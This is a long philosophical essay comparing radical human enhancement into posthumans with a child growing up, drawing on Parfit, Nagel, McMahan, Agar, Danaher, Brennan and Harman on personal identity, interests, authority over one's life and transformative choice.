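Identity is all or nothing, but Parfit suggested that survival, in the sense that matters, comes in degrees because direct links do. He imagined beings whose bodies last forever but whose memories, plans and characters are slowly replaced. They could call themselves immortal, but he thought it would be better for them to speak of earlier and later selves, because a listener would learn almost nothing about the speaker from "I spent years doing that." In a related example, he says that a being may be as distant from a remote later self as from his great-great-grandson.

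The long-lived adult would be rather like one of these beings. If Parfit is right, her relation to the posthuman she becomes may be more like the relation between the first and last of our ten generations than we expect. Hers is still one life in law and biology, but this may not give her much more reason to look forward to the last part of it than an ancestor has to look forward to the lives of her descendants.

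In a later article, *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), Parfit argues that it is not irrational to care less about the parts of one's future to which one has weaker links. The passing of time alone is no reason to care less, but the weakening of the links may be. He thinks this holds even though all of my future is equally mine. All my relatives are equally my relatives, including very distant cousins such as the birds outside the window, but I may still leave more money to my children. He doesn't claim that we must care less whenever the links are weaker, since we may treat the variation within an ordinary life as too small to matter. But he thinks the relation has to count for less if hardly any links are left. This applies to her, since only 0.2% of the links remain.

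### The contented infant

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He doesn't mind his condition, and a custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. Most people would still call this a terrible misfortune, above all for him. Yet nobody pitied him when he was in the same condition at three months old.

Nagel argues that a person's good or bad fortune mostly depends on their history and possibilities, not on their state at the moment. We pity the man because of who he was and who he could be now without the injury. A normal baby has lost nothing and has adulthood ahead of it. This also helps with the difficulty that dementia raised for Tomlin, because we can say that the patient has suffered a loss without deciding which account of well-being suits her present mind.

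A baby who grows up and a man whose injury reduces him to the condition of an infant undergo the same change in opposite directions. The difference between infant and adult is equally large in both cases, and few direct links connect the two stages. If weak links were enough to make a change bad, growing up would be a disaster comparable to the injury. So the direction of a change matters as well as its size, and people who fear becoming posthuman need a reason beyond how much they would change.

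It is harder to say what makes a change a gain or a loss. The injured man in Nagel's case loses abilities and the child gains them, so if only abilities matter, becoming posthuman resembles growing up. But the man also loses everything he cared about. Agar describes an enhanced judge who gains abilities but loses what she cared about, and no longer sees much in marriage or Jane Austen. Nagel's case doesn't show whether her change is a gain or a loss overall, because the injured man loses both.

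Nagel also asks whether lacking something can be a misfortune if no member of one's species has it. Blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and he thinks it would not be one for us if humans were naturally blind. He is less sure that the same is true of dying within about a century, even if everyone does, because living acquaints us with the goods that death takes away, whereas a mole cannot appreciate sight. If people normally lived for a thousand years, he says, death at 80 would be a tragedy. This suggests that we should not treat all posthuman capacities alike. Going without a longer healthy life may be a loss to someone who dies at 80, because she misses out on more of what she already knows to be good, while going without feelings that no human has ever had is more like the mole's blindness.

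### How much an infant has at stake

McMahan turned Parfit's idea into a theory of interests. How strong my present interest in a future good is depends on how great the good will be and how strongly I am related now to myself at the time I would have it. He calls this a time-relative interest. The relations that count are psychological links, chains of such links and, to a small degree, the mere continuation of a capacity for consciousness. Unlike Parfit, McMahan requires these relations to rest on the same working brain, so he would have no self-interested reason to care about a perfect replica of himself.

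The time-relative interest account explains why it seems worse for a young adult to die than for a fetus, although the fetus loses more years. *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* even holds that we have no interest in continuing to live when we have just begun to exist. According to *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019), a newborn has a slight connection with its adult self, so death harms it at least slightly.

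We can apply the same reasoning to growing up. As an illustration, suppose that the adult life ahead of an infant is worth 80 units, and that its links to that life have a strength of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A woman of twenty has 60 units ahead of her and an average link of 0.5. If we simply multiply, their interests are

$$80 \times 0.02 = 1.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 60 \times 0.5 = 30.$$

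The infant has more to gain but a far weaker interest in gaining it. Its interest in a permanent infancy might even be stronger than its interest in growing up. If a permanent infancy were worth only 10 units, but the links had a strength of 0.2 because the infant would stay much the same, the infant's interest in it would be 2. McMahan could reply that an infant has so little mental life that few links hold even from one month to the next. In that case, the infant has hardly any interest in either future.

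This is hard to believe. If somebody gave an infant a drug that kept it an infant for life, most people would think the infant had suffered a very great harm. *Can infants have interests in continued life?* argues that the people in an infant's life can anticipate its future on its behalf, even though the infant itself has no strong psychological connection to that future. McMahan could also count interests that a person will have later, as he once did to explain what is wrong with injuring a fetus. The fetus has only a weak interest in avoiding the injury, but the person who grows from it will have many strong interests that the injury frustrates. The drug, however, prevents such strong interests from ever arising, and on his theory that is what makes abortion nearly harmless.

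McMahan has also come to think that counting later interests often fails. Suppose a pregnant woman refuses folic acid and takes daily saunas, and as a result her daughter is born with spina bifida, a defect of the spine. The daughter's condition shapes whom she meets, what work she does and whom she marries. As an adult she may reasonably prefer the life she has, because almost everything she cares about belongs to it. She may never have reason to regret the injury for her own sake. Erin, the woman whose pills kept her a child, may be in a similar position. Her friends, games and carers belong to the life she has, and she might never have reason to wish she had grown up.

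One could respond by keeping McMahan's theory and giving up the comparison with childhood. Growing up would then be no misfortune for an infant mainly because infants have little stake in the distant future, and we could infer nothing from this about adults, who have a large one. But the theory doesn't imply that becoming posthuman would be bad for an adult either. Her strong interests concern the next few decades, and if the change is slow enough, most of them will be satisfied before it has gone very far. Her interest in a posthuman life two centuries away would be weak, at only 0.2% of that life's value. But if that life were worth 10,000 units, her interest would still come to 20, which is not trivial.

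The other response is that the infant obviously has a strong interest in growing up, so the theory must have left something out. I think this is the natural conclusion for anyone who accepts Nagel's explanation, in which a person's possibilities count as well as the links.

If that is right, weak links don't always mean a weak interest, and the long-lived adult may have a large stake in her posthuman future after all. The remaining difference is that an infant will normally become an adult if she is fed and looked after, whereas becoming posthuman takes more than ordinary care.

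### Living on with different aims

Bernard Williams's 1973 essay on survival discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for three hundred years thanks to an elixir. She has become cold and bored, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies. Williams set two conditions that an endless life would have to meet before he could want it. He must be the one who lives on, and the life ahead must fit the aims he now has in wanting to survive. Elina kept the same character and ran out of things that could matter to someone with that character. A change of character might have cured her boredom, but then the life ahead might no longer have fit her aims.

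A child's growth seems to fail Williams's second condition. A four-year-old may want to drive a train and live with her mother forever, and a career in tax law would satisfy neither wish. Yet few people think growing up is bad for her. One explanation is that the condition concerns what a person has reason to look forward to, which may differ from what will be good for her. Adulthood can be good for the girl even if nothing she cares about now gives her a reason to want it.

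Another explanation is that small children have few of what Williams called categorical desires. These desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see one's children settled, give a person a reason to go on living. A conditional desire, such as the wish to scratch an itch, matters only if the person will be alive anyway. Someone with few categorical desires has little that a future life could leave unfulfilled, but adults usually have many. If this is why the girl loses so little, her case offers no reassurance to an adult whose posthuman self would abandon the book and forget the children.

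The adult might reply that each stage of her life only has to satisfy the aims she had in the stage before. At eighty she wants to live another twenty years, and at a hundred she will have new aims and want twenty more. This is another chain with the same weakness, since a series of acceptable steps can end somewhere she would now find repellent. More discusses Parfit's example of a young revolutionary who fears he will become a satisfied supporter of the established order. The change may be gradual enough for him to survive it, but he has no reason to welcome surviving in that way.

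More has a better answer for people who want to change. He thinks we may reasonably care more about a later self than the strength of our links to it alone would justify, because we may value our life as a whole, see the later self as closer to our ideal, or make self-transformation one of our main aims. A woman who has always wanted to be wiser and less afraid can recognise a wiser, braver posthuman as what she hoped for, even if they share little else. An adult is better placed here than a child, who can hardly have such an ideal in any detail. But the answer works only if people have such aims and the posthuman fulfils them.

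### Would enhancement enhance you?

An attractive future is no use to me if somebody else lives it. Schneider argues that an enhancement which removes one of my essential properties, meaning a property I can't exist without, ends my existence and gives the sharper mind to another person. I would probably survive the deletion of a few bad chess habits, but not the erasure of my whole childhood. Transhumanists have not explained whether I would survive the cases in between, such as a chip that expands working memory or a new sense like echolocation. Since becoming posthuman would involve such changes, Schneider warns that it may be an "alluring path to suicide".

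Schneider tests the psychological account by imagining an astronaut. A machine scans his brain, destroys it and sends the pattern to a distant planet, where another machine builds an exact duplicate of him. If the first machine had failed to destroy his brain, he would still be on Earth, and the man on the planet would be a copy. Schneider concludes that the man is a copy in either case, since whether one person lives or dies can't determine who someone else is. If so, having the same pattern is not enough for survival. She then imagines doctors who replace 1% of a patient's neurons with silicon at each visit. The patient surely survives the first visit. By the last, the patient's brain is made entirely of new matter, like the duplicate's, yet no single visit seems to be the one the patient fails to survive.

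Parfit would reply that the duplicate may have what matters in survival even if he isn't the astronaut. But the comparison with childhood doesn't depend on that reply, because a child's brain develops through its own activity and nobody copies or replaces it. Schneider herself suggests that changes which mimic the brain's natural processes should be safe on the psychological account. Children acquire language, reading and sexual desire as they grow up. Each is at least as great an addition as a better working memory, and nobody thinks the children die in the process. So the size of an addition can't be what threatens survival, though its speed or source might. Bostrom lists seven conditions under which he thinks a person could become posthuman and keep her identity. They include gradual change and free choice at each step, so they fit this conclusion well.

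Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, raises a different objection, aimed at people who hope to replace their nervous systems or upload their minds to computers. They want to become posthuman so that they themselves can escape death and enjoy what comes after. Weir thinks this makes sense only if being me is a deep, all-or-nothing fact beyond any continuity of mind or body, but that view gives no reason to think an upload would be me. To explain why it would be, transhumanists say that a person is just a pattern that can continue in another material. If that is all a person is, Parfit's arguments suggest that identity doesn't matter, which would take away the reason for wanting to survive as an upload.

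Ernest Sosa's work suggests one reply. Someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are solids with six square faces should value such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Similarly, if survival turns out to be continuity, we should value continuity. Weir answers that if I prize amethyst because I believe it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learn that it is ordinary violet quartz, I may reasonably prize it less. Which comparison fits depends on whether we value survival because we believe in a deep further fact. It is not obvious that most people do, since someone who wants to live to see her daughter's wedding may never have thought about such a fact.

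David Chalmers argues, to those who believe in the deep fact, that if a person survives having 1% of their brain replaced by a circuit that does the same job, they should survive each later step too, since the steps are all alike. Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Unlike Lego, the circuits would keep the brain working, but Chalmers can't assume that this preserves the person, because that is what he set out to prove.

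Parfit's own article on rationality offers a stronger reply. Weir says that on Parfit's view the continuities deserve only modest concern compared with the value we normally place on survival. But Parfit compares the supposed further fact to the sun and the continuities to the moon seen by day. The moon looks faint while the sun is up and may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun has set. Likewise, if the further fact never existed, the continuities may matter less than we thought survival did and still matter more than anything else. People who accept this can want to become posthuman for much the same reasons as before.

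The dilemma is also much weaker against slow change in a living brain. If there is no deep fact, a child who grows up has only continuity too, and so does everyone who expects to wake up tomorrow. The long-lived adult is no worse off, except that her links to her earlier self may be weaker. If there is a deep fact, we have no better evidence that it persists in a growing child than in an adult whose brain changes equally slowly. Weir allows that his argument may not extend to more moderate forms of transhumanism, and it gives the woman who is still healthy at 170 no reason to worry.

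Weir adds that anyone who values the continuities should prefer enhancements that change as little as possible. That would follow if the continuities were all that mattered, but More's ideals and Nagel's possibilities can give a person reason to accept weaker ones for a better life. As Danaher tells Agar, the risk to identity also matters less when the alternative is death. A woman of eighty who refuses enhancement to remain herself may live only ten more years.

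## Why human adulthood may not be a second childhood

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected opponents of enhancement of an irrational bias towards the way things already are. They asked these opponents why, if most people are glad to have grown up, we shouldn't do it again. As Danaher explains in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, this comparison treats human adulthood as a second childhood, with posthuman adulthood still to come. Agar (2013) rejects the comparison in *Truly Human Enhancement*, for reasons concerning memory, authority over one's own life, the lack of anyone to guide us, and the prospect of endless enhancement.

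### A past too small to remember

Agar thinks that becoming posthuman would disrupt a mind more than growing up does. Children acquire their skills slowly, through practice. He contrasts this with an implant that replaces the parts of the brain responsible for mathematics and gives its owner mathematical ability quickly and with little effort. But this objection applies to only one way of becoming posthuman, and there may be slower ways. His argument from memory would apply even to somebody who changed gradually.

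Danaher sets out the argument in an article for the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies. The brain stores an outline of what happened, and people remember by filling it in with what they now know and care about. In his last years Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot that he had been president. Agar suspects that Reagan still had many of the outlines but had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in. A posthuman would have plenty of knowledge, and probably recordings too, but she might not think her human past worth the trouble. Danaher was pleased with himself for cycling 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, but a radically enhanced Danaher might find the ride too trivial to remember. Agar also uses a character from Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, a woman from a society with sixteenth-century technology. After she gains the power to sense radio waves and switch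 off pain, she cares less and less about who she used to be.

Agar claims only that this could happen, and that we would be wise to avoid the risk. His argument doesn't require that the human cease to exist, only that her later life lack what makes survival worth having from her present point of view. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, also reports Agar's point that a person's interest in keeping her memories and values is strong before enhancement and weaker afterwards. She therefore can't rely on her later self to protect them.

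Danaher compares her to a young man deciding whether to smoke. Danaher scores not smoking as 0 for the young man now and 1 later, and smoking as 1 now and −1 later. By the young man's present standards, not smoking totals 1 and smoking totals 0, so he should not start. But his addicted later self would get 1 from smoking and −1 from going without. If the young man wants to protect his health, he should avoid becoming that later self.

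Agar suggests that posthumans would lose interest in their past. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls his psychology speculative and says that enhancement might just as well strengthen personal memory over long periods. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't fully answer Agar, since his posthuman could remember her past but doesn't care to.

Growing up provides better evidence. Few adults think it a disaster that they have forgotten being two, and people don't always forget their early achievements once they become easy. A woman who regularly swims forty lengths may still treasure the memory of her first, because she knows what it meant to her as a girl. An enhanced Danaher might feel the same about his bicycle ride. The woman in Banks's novel had a particular reason to lose interest in her past, since her people, as Danaher mentions, were backward and patriarchal.

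Another of Agar's examples suggests that memory isn't the main problem. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over sleeping people, who keep all their memories but no longer feel love or ambition. Their intact memories don't reassure us, because we are frightened that they have stopped caring. Davies argues that this worry depends on how much people care about the values they would lose, and not on whether they leave humanity behind. His example is much like Parfit's young revolutionary, whose later self would still be human.

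Adults often have more to lose by becoming posthuman than children do by growing up. A child's closest ties are usually to people who expect her to change and hope that she will. A husband and wife have no such understanding about becoming posthuman. Agar imagines that only one of them undergoes radical cognitive enhancement, and Davies suggests that they might become rather like an adult and a child, still fond of each other but no longer equals. If both change, Agar expects their interests to drift apart. So becoming posthuman could break kinds of ties that small children don't yet have. Davies adds that this would matter less to people whose sense of who they are doesn't rest on such relationships, so it can't be a reason for everybody to refuse.

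### Who has the last word

Agar defines an adult as a being with the physical, cognitive and emotional resources to make final plans for its life. He avoids a list of human traits because he thinks that would unfairly favour our own species. In his view, no one has higher authority than an adult on questions about that adult's own basic values, and childhood prepares for this. If a girl of eight decides to devote her life to ponies, the woman she becomes may overrule her, but nobody may overrule a woman who makes the same decision at forty.

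Someone who expects to become posthuman would be back in the girl's position. A later self whose values she can't predict would make the final judgment about her marriage, her work and her politics. An adult who means to stay human can already make that judgment herself, and Agar sees no good reason for her to give that up.

In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, Danaher objects that this argument comes close to making its conclusion true by definition. If we define adulthood as the stage after which no further change of values has any authority, then human adults have nothing to grow into. He also doubts that one period of a life should have authority over another. In the clearest case he can find, the earlier period has authority over the later one. When illness takes away a patient's capacity to decide, we should probably look to what the patient wanted earlier.

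Agar answered in his letter that authority rests on rational capacities. Adults often choose badly, but they have the capacity to choose well. Parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasive the child's reasons, because the adult the child becomes will be better informed and may reject the choice. He allows that children could escape the authority of their adult selves by resolving not to grow up, but most are eager to do the things their parents do. Similarly, a posthuman self has authority over a human adult only if that adult expects to become posthuman.

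This deals with the charge of circularity, since we can find out what somebody is capable of without first deciding whether enhancement is good for her. But it creates another difficulty. If two women of forty have equally good minds and one has booked a course of radical enhancement, then on Agar's view only her plans are subject to a later self's judgement. Since the women have the same capacities, capacities can't explain why one has final authority over her plans and the other doesn't. Likewise, if Erin had resolved at eight to take her pills and never grow up, she would have had no adult self to answer to, but her lack of judgement would still have been reason enough not to let her join the army.

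It seems better to separate the authority to run one's own life from the prudence of planning for foreseeable changes. A woman who expects to move to Norway next spring would be foolish to sign a ten-year lease in Leeds, but that doesn't make her a child. A woman who has arranged to be enhanced must plan for far greater changes, and may have to guess at much of what they will involve, but the plans are still hers to make. If capacities give adults their authority, then Agar is right that human adulthood isn't a childhood, and deciding to be enhanced doesn't make it one.

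In *On Becoming an Adult*, Franklin-Hall (2013) argues that adults differ from adolescents in their stage of life rather than their capacities. Many sixteen-year-olds reason as well as plenty of adults do. A mother may still be stricter with her sixteen-year-old than with her twenty-two-year-old, even if she admits that the younger one is more mature. Franklin-Hall argues that making the sixteen-year-old wait a few years takes little from him because he is at the beginning of his life. He hasn't yet built anything around a career or a marriage, and everybody knows that his turn will come. Similar control over an adult would interrupt a life already under way.

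Franklin-Hall adds that for a race of Methuselahs, the apprenticeship might well last one or two hundred years, so a person born into such a race might still be a minor at ninety. But a woman of forty who learns that she can live for a thousand years has already chosen her work and her husband, and the extra centuries wouldn't turn her back into a minor. This supports Agar's claim that human adulthood is a real adulthood, but it gives the woman no reason to refuse the extra centuries.

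### Nobody to ask

Parents keep children from committing themselves too early. A seven-year-old who swears he will be a monk, for example, doesn't have to take vows. An adult who expects to become posthuman has no posthuman parents to guide her, so she can't tell which of her commitments are likely to last, and Agar thinks this uncertainty would weaken all of them. Danaher replies that whoever changes first can guide the others, but the first people to change would still have no guide.

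In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) thinks this lack of guidance is the main difficulty, more than the change of values. People change their values whenever they have children, train as doctors or join the army, and they manage partly because they have watched others do it. The first person to undergo radical enhancement would have no role models, mentors or self-help books. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to something she can already picture, if imperfectly, whereas a young American who travels around Europe to find herself is having an adventure. For now, he says, radical enhancement could only be an adventure, and a risky one. That is a reason to hesitate, but it would weaken as more people went ahead.

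A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Agar's separate argument about who would go first in trials of treatments to extend life. He argues that few young, healthy and comfortably off people would risk the decades they already expect to have, so researchers would end up paying the poor and desperate to take the risk, and richer people would enjoy the results. The reviewer agrees that this would be wrong, and that we should give up the goal if there were no other way, but calls the prediction speculative. If Agar is right, our guides would be people who had little choice about becoming posthuman, which would be a serious moral problem for Danaher's reply.

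Guides who had once been human would know human adulthood from the inside, as parents know childhood. But their advice would be narrower than a parent's. Someone who had gained only a perfect memory couldn't tell us much about living with entirely new emotions. We would also have to decide how far to trust the guides' enthusiasm, since the replacements in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* warmly recommend their new condition too.

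### Always one stage from adulthood

Agar's argument from regress begins with the thought that a posthuman might want to be enhanced again and again. If each stage is a childhood to the next, she will never reach adulthood. Agar cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who hopes to saturate the cosmos with intelligence. As Danaher notes, that project would end if the cosmos is finite, but the childhood would still be very long.

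Suppose a woman lives for a thousand years and becomes a much more capable being at the end of every century except the last. If a stage of her life has authority only when no more capable stage will follow, then only her final hundred years have authority. If she went on becoming more capable forever, no stage of her life would have it.

Although that sounds dreadful, she would still control her own life. A child lacks that control because adults have it, but nobody tells this woman when to go to bed. Her later selves can't give her orders, since they don't exist yet, and by the time they do, her earlier centuries will be over. She lacks only the assurance that her present values will be her final ones. Many scientists carry on working even though they expect better theories to replace theirs.

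The rule would also treat ordinary adults as children. A woman of thirty can expect to be wiser at fifty, so if authority always passed to the better informed later self, she would have no authority at thirty. Agar doesn't believe that. He needs authority to begin once a person is capable enough, even if she will improve later. But then authority also begins in the first century of the long life, and there is no regress.

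The remaining worry is about how fast people change. Raising a child takes about twenty years. A woman who changes deeply once a century has time to raise one and enjoy her grandchildren. If she changed as deeply every five years, she might lose interest in her son before he learnt to read, which would be bad for both of them. So unending enhancement could be bad if the stages were too short for what people want to do in them, but with longer stages it looks merely unfamiliar. She could also stop at any stage, and Agar would then have to treat her as an adult, since she would no longer expect an enhanced self to overrule her.

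It would be worse if other people enforced the regress. Franklin-Hall thinks we can justify holding adolescents back partly because everyone knows it will end within a few years. Suppose the most advanced posthumans managed the affairs of everybody below them, because the others were supposedly still growing up. Those who kept changing but never caught up would really be in a perpetual childhood, since they would never get to manage their own affairs.

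### Slow change and a long line of descendants

Danaher suggested that people might become posthuman by degrees, with each stage closely tied to the one before. Agar replied that sudden dementia is terrifying, but that we should try to prevent slow dementia too. He is right that slowness can't make a bad change good. But dementia is bad at any speed because of what the patient loses, so the comparison is relevant to enhancement only if we already think that a posthuman life is something to dread. It also doesn't support his complaint that the mathematical implant would change someone too abruptly.

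The disagreement is now about where people would end up, and Agar's claims about this are modest. He says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee. But he thinks becoming either would be unwise for him, given his own values, because much of what he cares about depends on human-level abilities. He concedes to Danaher that children born into a society of posthumans would not face this problem, though he thinks human parents may reasonably prefer to have human children.

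Agar also approves of moderate enhancement, which takes abilities to levels within or just beyond what human beings can now reach. Cian Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, asks why we shouldn't simply repeat it. A society would enhance itself moderately and wait until the new abilities had become normal. A later generation would take another moderate step, and so on. Eventually people would have abilities that seem radical to us, although the latest step would seem small to them. If each generation improved some ability by 10%, to take an invented figure, the totals after ten and twenty-five generations would be

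$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.1^{25} \approx 10.8$$

times the original level. Brennan adds three caveats, to make sure that no individual goes through a radical change:

- The effects of any new enhancement must be moderate compared with the recipient's own baseline.
- That baseline is what the recipient can do at the age of two or later.
- Some enhancements must take place before birth or in early childhood.

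The caveats about age are there because every new baby would otherwise start without any enhancements. A child of the twenty-fifth generation needs all the earlier enhancements as well as the latest one, which together amount to a radical enhancement. Brennan would supply them before she has values to lose or more than a rudimentary sense of herself. Since people forget their first years, she would have no human past to find trivial. It is hard to name anything that a newborn would lose by this, unless the life ahead of her were worse than an ordinary human one. Brennan therefore seems to have a reason not to count this change, although it is the largest one and one might suspect him of measuring change from a later age just to exclude it.

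Brennan's version also bars society from taking a radical step, even if it is the only next step available. Long pauses between steps would give scientists time to look for hidden tipping points, and each generation would have a say in whether to continue. Blackford also thinks that moderate enhancement should come before radical enhancement, with regular chances to take stock. Brennan admits that his version will disappoint many transhumanists, who are unlikely to live long enough to benefit.

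Agar's four objections have little force against this plan, mainly because nobody in it goes through the change that worries him. A woman of the twenty-fifth generation has no human past to lose touch with. Her parents are nearly as able as she is and can guide her. When she grows up, she makes her own final plans. She isn't still waiting for her own adulthood, because the next stage belongs to her children. Like everyone else in the line, she grows up once, in the usual way. The change from human to posthuman happens across generations, so, as in the case of the ten generations, nobody is first human and later posthuman. The plan therefore doesn't support Bostrom's thesis about becoming posthuman.

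Brennan accepts that something would be lost, since the descendants might be unable to relate to their unenhanced ancestors or care about what those ancestors achieved. To consider whether the short time involved would help, he imagines that *Homo sapiens* had evolved from *Homo erectus* only 500 years ago. He thinks we would be more curious about *Homo erectus* than we are now, but only as a matter of biology, and our interest in culture and philosophy would stay with our own kind. He sees the loss as something that comes with progress. It differs from the loss Agar fears because no individual would stop caring about the human past.

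The plan allows for one kind of person who grows up into a posthuman. Some groups might refuse every enhancement, as the Amish shun much modern technology, and a member might later want to catch up. Brennan would allow her a radical enhancement after a full assessment and with her informed consent. He compares the procedure to voluntary euthanasia, because her identity might not survive it. In other respects she would be much like a child, since posthumans would already be there to guide her and she could see around her the adulthood she was aiming at. The comparison with growing up fits her better than it fits anyone alive today, but she can exist only if other people have become posthuman before her.

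## When does later approval show that a change was growth?

The posthumans in Brennan's plan would probably tell a latecomer that they are glad to be what they are, just as most adults say they are glad they grew up. But a change that gives people new values may also give them the values by which they approve of it. The same problem comes up in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if they themselves would judge that it left them better off. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) reports that Sunstein later worried, with the philosopher L. A. Paul, that some nudges pass this test only because they change what people value.

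### Judges who know both lives

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by nearly everyone who knows both. Bostrom uses a version of this test to argue for longer lives. He says a healthy woman of 90 is a better judge of whether another year is worth having than she was at 20 or 40. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who spoke for them had expected them to give up much more time. But Bostrom acknowledges that if the fear of death is irrational, people close to death may be worse judges than the rest of us.

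Mill's test works fairly well when a woman of 90 judges her life at 40, because she remembers it and still cares about many of the same things. It works less well for early childhood, since hardly anyone remembers being two. Mill also required his judges to be equally able to enjoy both pleasures, and adults fail this condition too. A father who is bored after ten minutes of hide-and-seek is a poor judge of how good the game is for his daughter. Mill thought that people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher. By the same reasoning, adults may prefer their own pleasures because they can no longer enjoy a child's.

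Nobody has lived as a posthuman, so nobody can yet judge that comparison. The first posthumans would qualify as judges only if they could still enjoy human life. Reversible enhancements would help. Suppose a woman could switch a new emotion on and off, and spent alternate months with and without it. If she preferred having it even during the months without it, she would be the kind of judge Mill wanted. If she always preferred whichever condition she was in, we would learn only that people get used to their current condition.

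### Minds we cannot yet understand

Bostrom also discusses a version of the dispositional theory of value, on which something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it. He doesn't claim that anybody meets this standard. The very old and the very gifted are the best judges we have, but better information might change their opinion.

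The theory runs into difficulty over what perfect acquaintance would involve. To be acquainted with a posthuman emotion, a woman might have to feel it, and feeling it might change her values. The theory would then rely on her judgment after the change. That judgment may be unreliable, since somebody perfectly acquainted with heroin would presumably crave it. A defender of the theory can reply that a craving makes people less than perfectly rational, which seems right. But then we have to know which changes of value leave a person's reason intact before we can apply the theory, and that is most of what we wanted to learn from it.

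Vaccari argues that unknowns cannot be reasons, so we can't have a reason to become something we don't understand. He finds four accounts of value in Bostrom's writings and thinks that none of them solves this problem. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), the philosopher David Roden discusses the possibility that posthumans would be so unlike us that we couldn't understand them in human terms. He thinks we can't evaluate such beings before they exist. But since our own technology might produce them, he concludes that we have an interest in understanding them, and therefore in making or becoming them.

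Wanting to know whether posthuman life is good is a weak reason to try it, just as wanting to know whether a mushroom is poisonous is a weak reason to eat it. It is also unclear whether the experiment would work. People who stayed human might watch posthumans for years without understanding them, and people who became posthuman would judge the result by posthuman values. This problem also affects only the strangest posthumans, since we can understand the life of a healthy woman of 170 well enough to want it.

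### The vampire's friends

In Paul's best-known example, which has a short version on Oxford University Press's blog, you have the chance to become a vampire, and everyone you know who has done it loves it. They tell you that life has a purpose it never had when they were human, but that they can't really explain it to a mere human. Paul calls an experience transformative if you have to go through it to know what it will be like for you and it also changes your core preferences. She concludes that you can't rationally choose to become a vampire by comparing what the two lives would be like, because you don't know what a vampire's life is like. Even if you did, you would have to decide whether to compare the lives by your present preferences or by a vampire's.

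Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. According to a review of her book *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, you could become a vampire to find out what it is like, whether or not you end up enjoying it. A curious person might choose on that basis, but this doesn't help us recognise growth, since somebody who tries heroin out of curiosity also makes a discovery.

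Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, disputes Paul's claim that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine in advance. She argues that even if they were, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what other people tell her. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their own children exist. Asking narrower questions would partly address this problem. The vampires could tell you whether they sleep well, whether they still visit their mothers, and how many of them have tried to change back. These answers would depend less on their new values than a general report that being a vampire is wonderful would. You would still have to decide how much each answer mattered to you.

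### Glad either way

In an earlier article, *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Harman explains how gladness can mislead us even when it is reasonable. One evening she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She knew she would be glad the next day if she worked, and she rightly took this as a reason to work. But suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby, and knows she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman still thinks the girl should wait. Her later gladness would be reasonable because she would love that particular child, but she doesn't love that child yet, so she doesn't have the same reason now.

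Harman's more controversial case is about parents who must decide whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they may later be glad, because they love the person their son has become and deafness has shaped him. He may be glad too. Harman thinks they are right to feel this way, but that the parents should still have chosen the implant. Many deaf people would reject this conclusion, but the case of the fourteen-year-old is enough to support her argument.

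The argument is against a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. The principle is that you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer it and be in no worse a position to know or evaluate the facts. The matching principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer changes as we come to love new people and as the people we love change.

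The fourteen-year-old would also be glad of her choice if she waited to have a child. She might have a son, Tommy, in her twenties, and be unable to wish that he didn't exist. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who is barely managing with four children. If Mary had a fifth, the whole family would be considerably worse off, but she would be more intensely glad of that child than she would ever be of having stopped at four.

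According to Harman, expecting to be glad of a choice is good evidence for it when we will be glad because it was better, but poor evidence when we will be glad because of misleading information, love for a particular person, or an inability to identify with the person we would otherwise have been. Love and this inability to identify both affect adults looking back on growing up. A woman of forty loves a husband she would never have married had she stayed a child, and she can hardly imagine being a forty-year-old who never grew up. Erin, who took the pills and stayed a child, would probably be glad she did, too.

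Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, discusses Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Even if she would have been happier without that loss, Adams thinks it would have been unreasonable for her, as an adult, to wish for her own sake that it had never happened. No day of that other life would have been much like any she actually lived after that age. It would have had few of her actual joys, sorrows and projects, so wishing for it would have been very like wishing that she had never existed. Adams says that the other life had no "self-interest relation" to her actual one. Adams's view is compatible with thinking that anyone who could have saved her sight and hearing in infancy should have done so.

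Adams says that this relation is weaker the earlier the two lives diverge, and that it tends to fade over time. A permanent childhood diverges from an ordinary life very early, so we should expect adults to be glad they grew up whether or not it was better for them. Someone who becomes posthuman has already lived as an adult. For some years she may still care about the life she would otherwise have had, so her opinion at 90 may be more useful than her opinion at 230.

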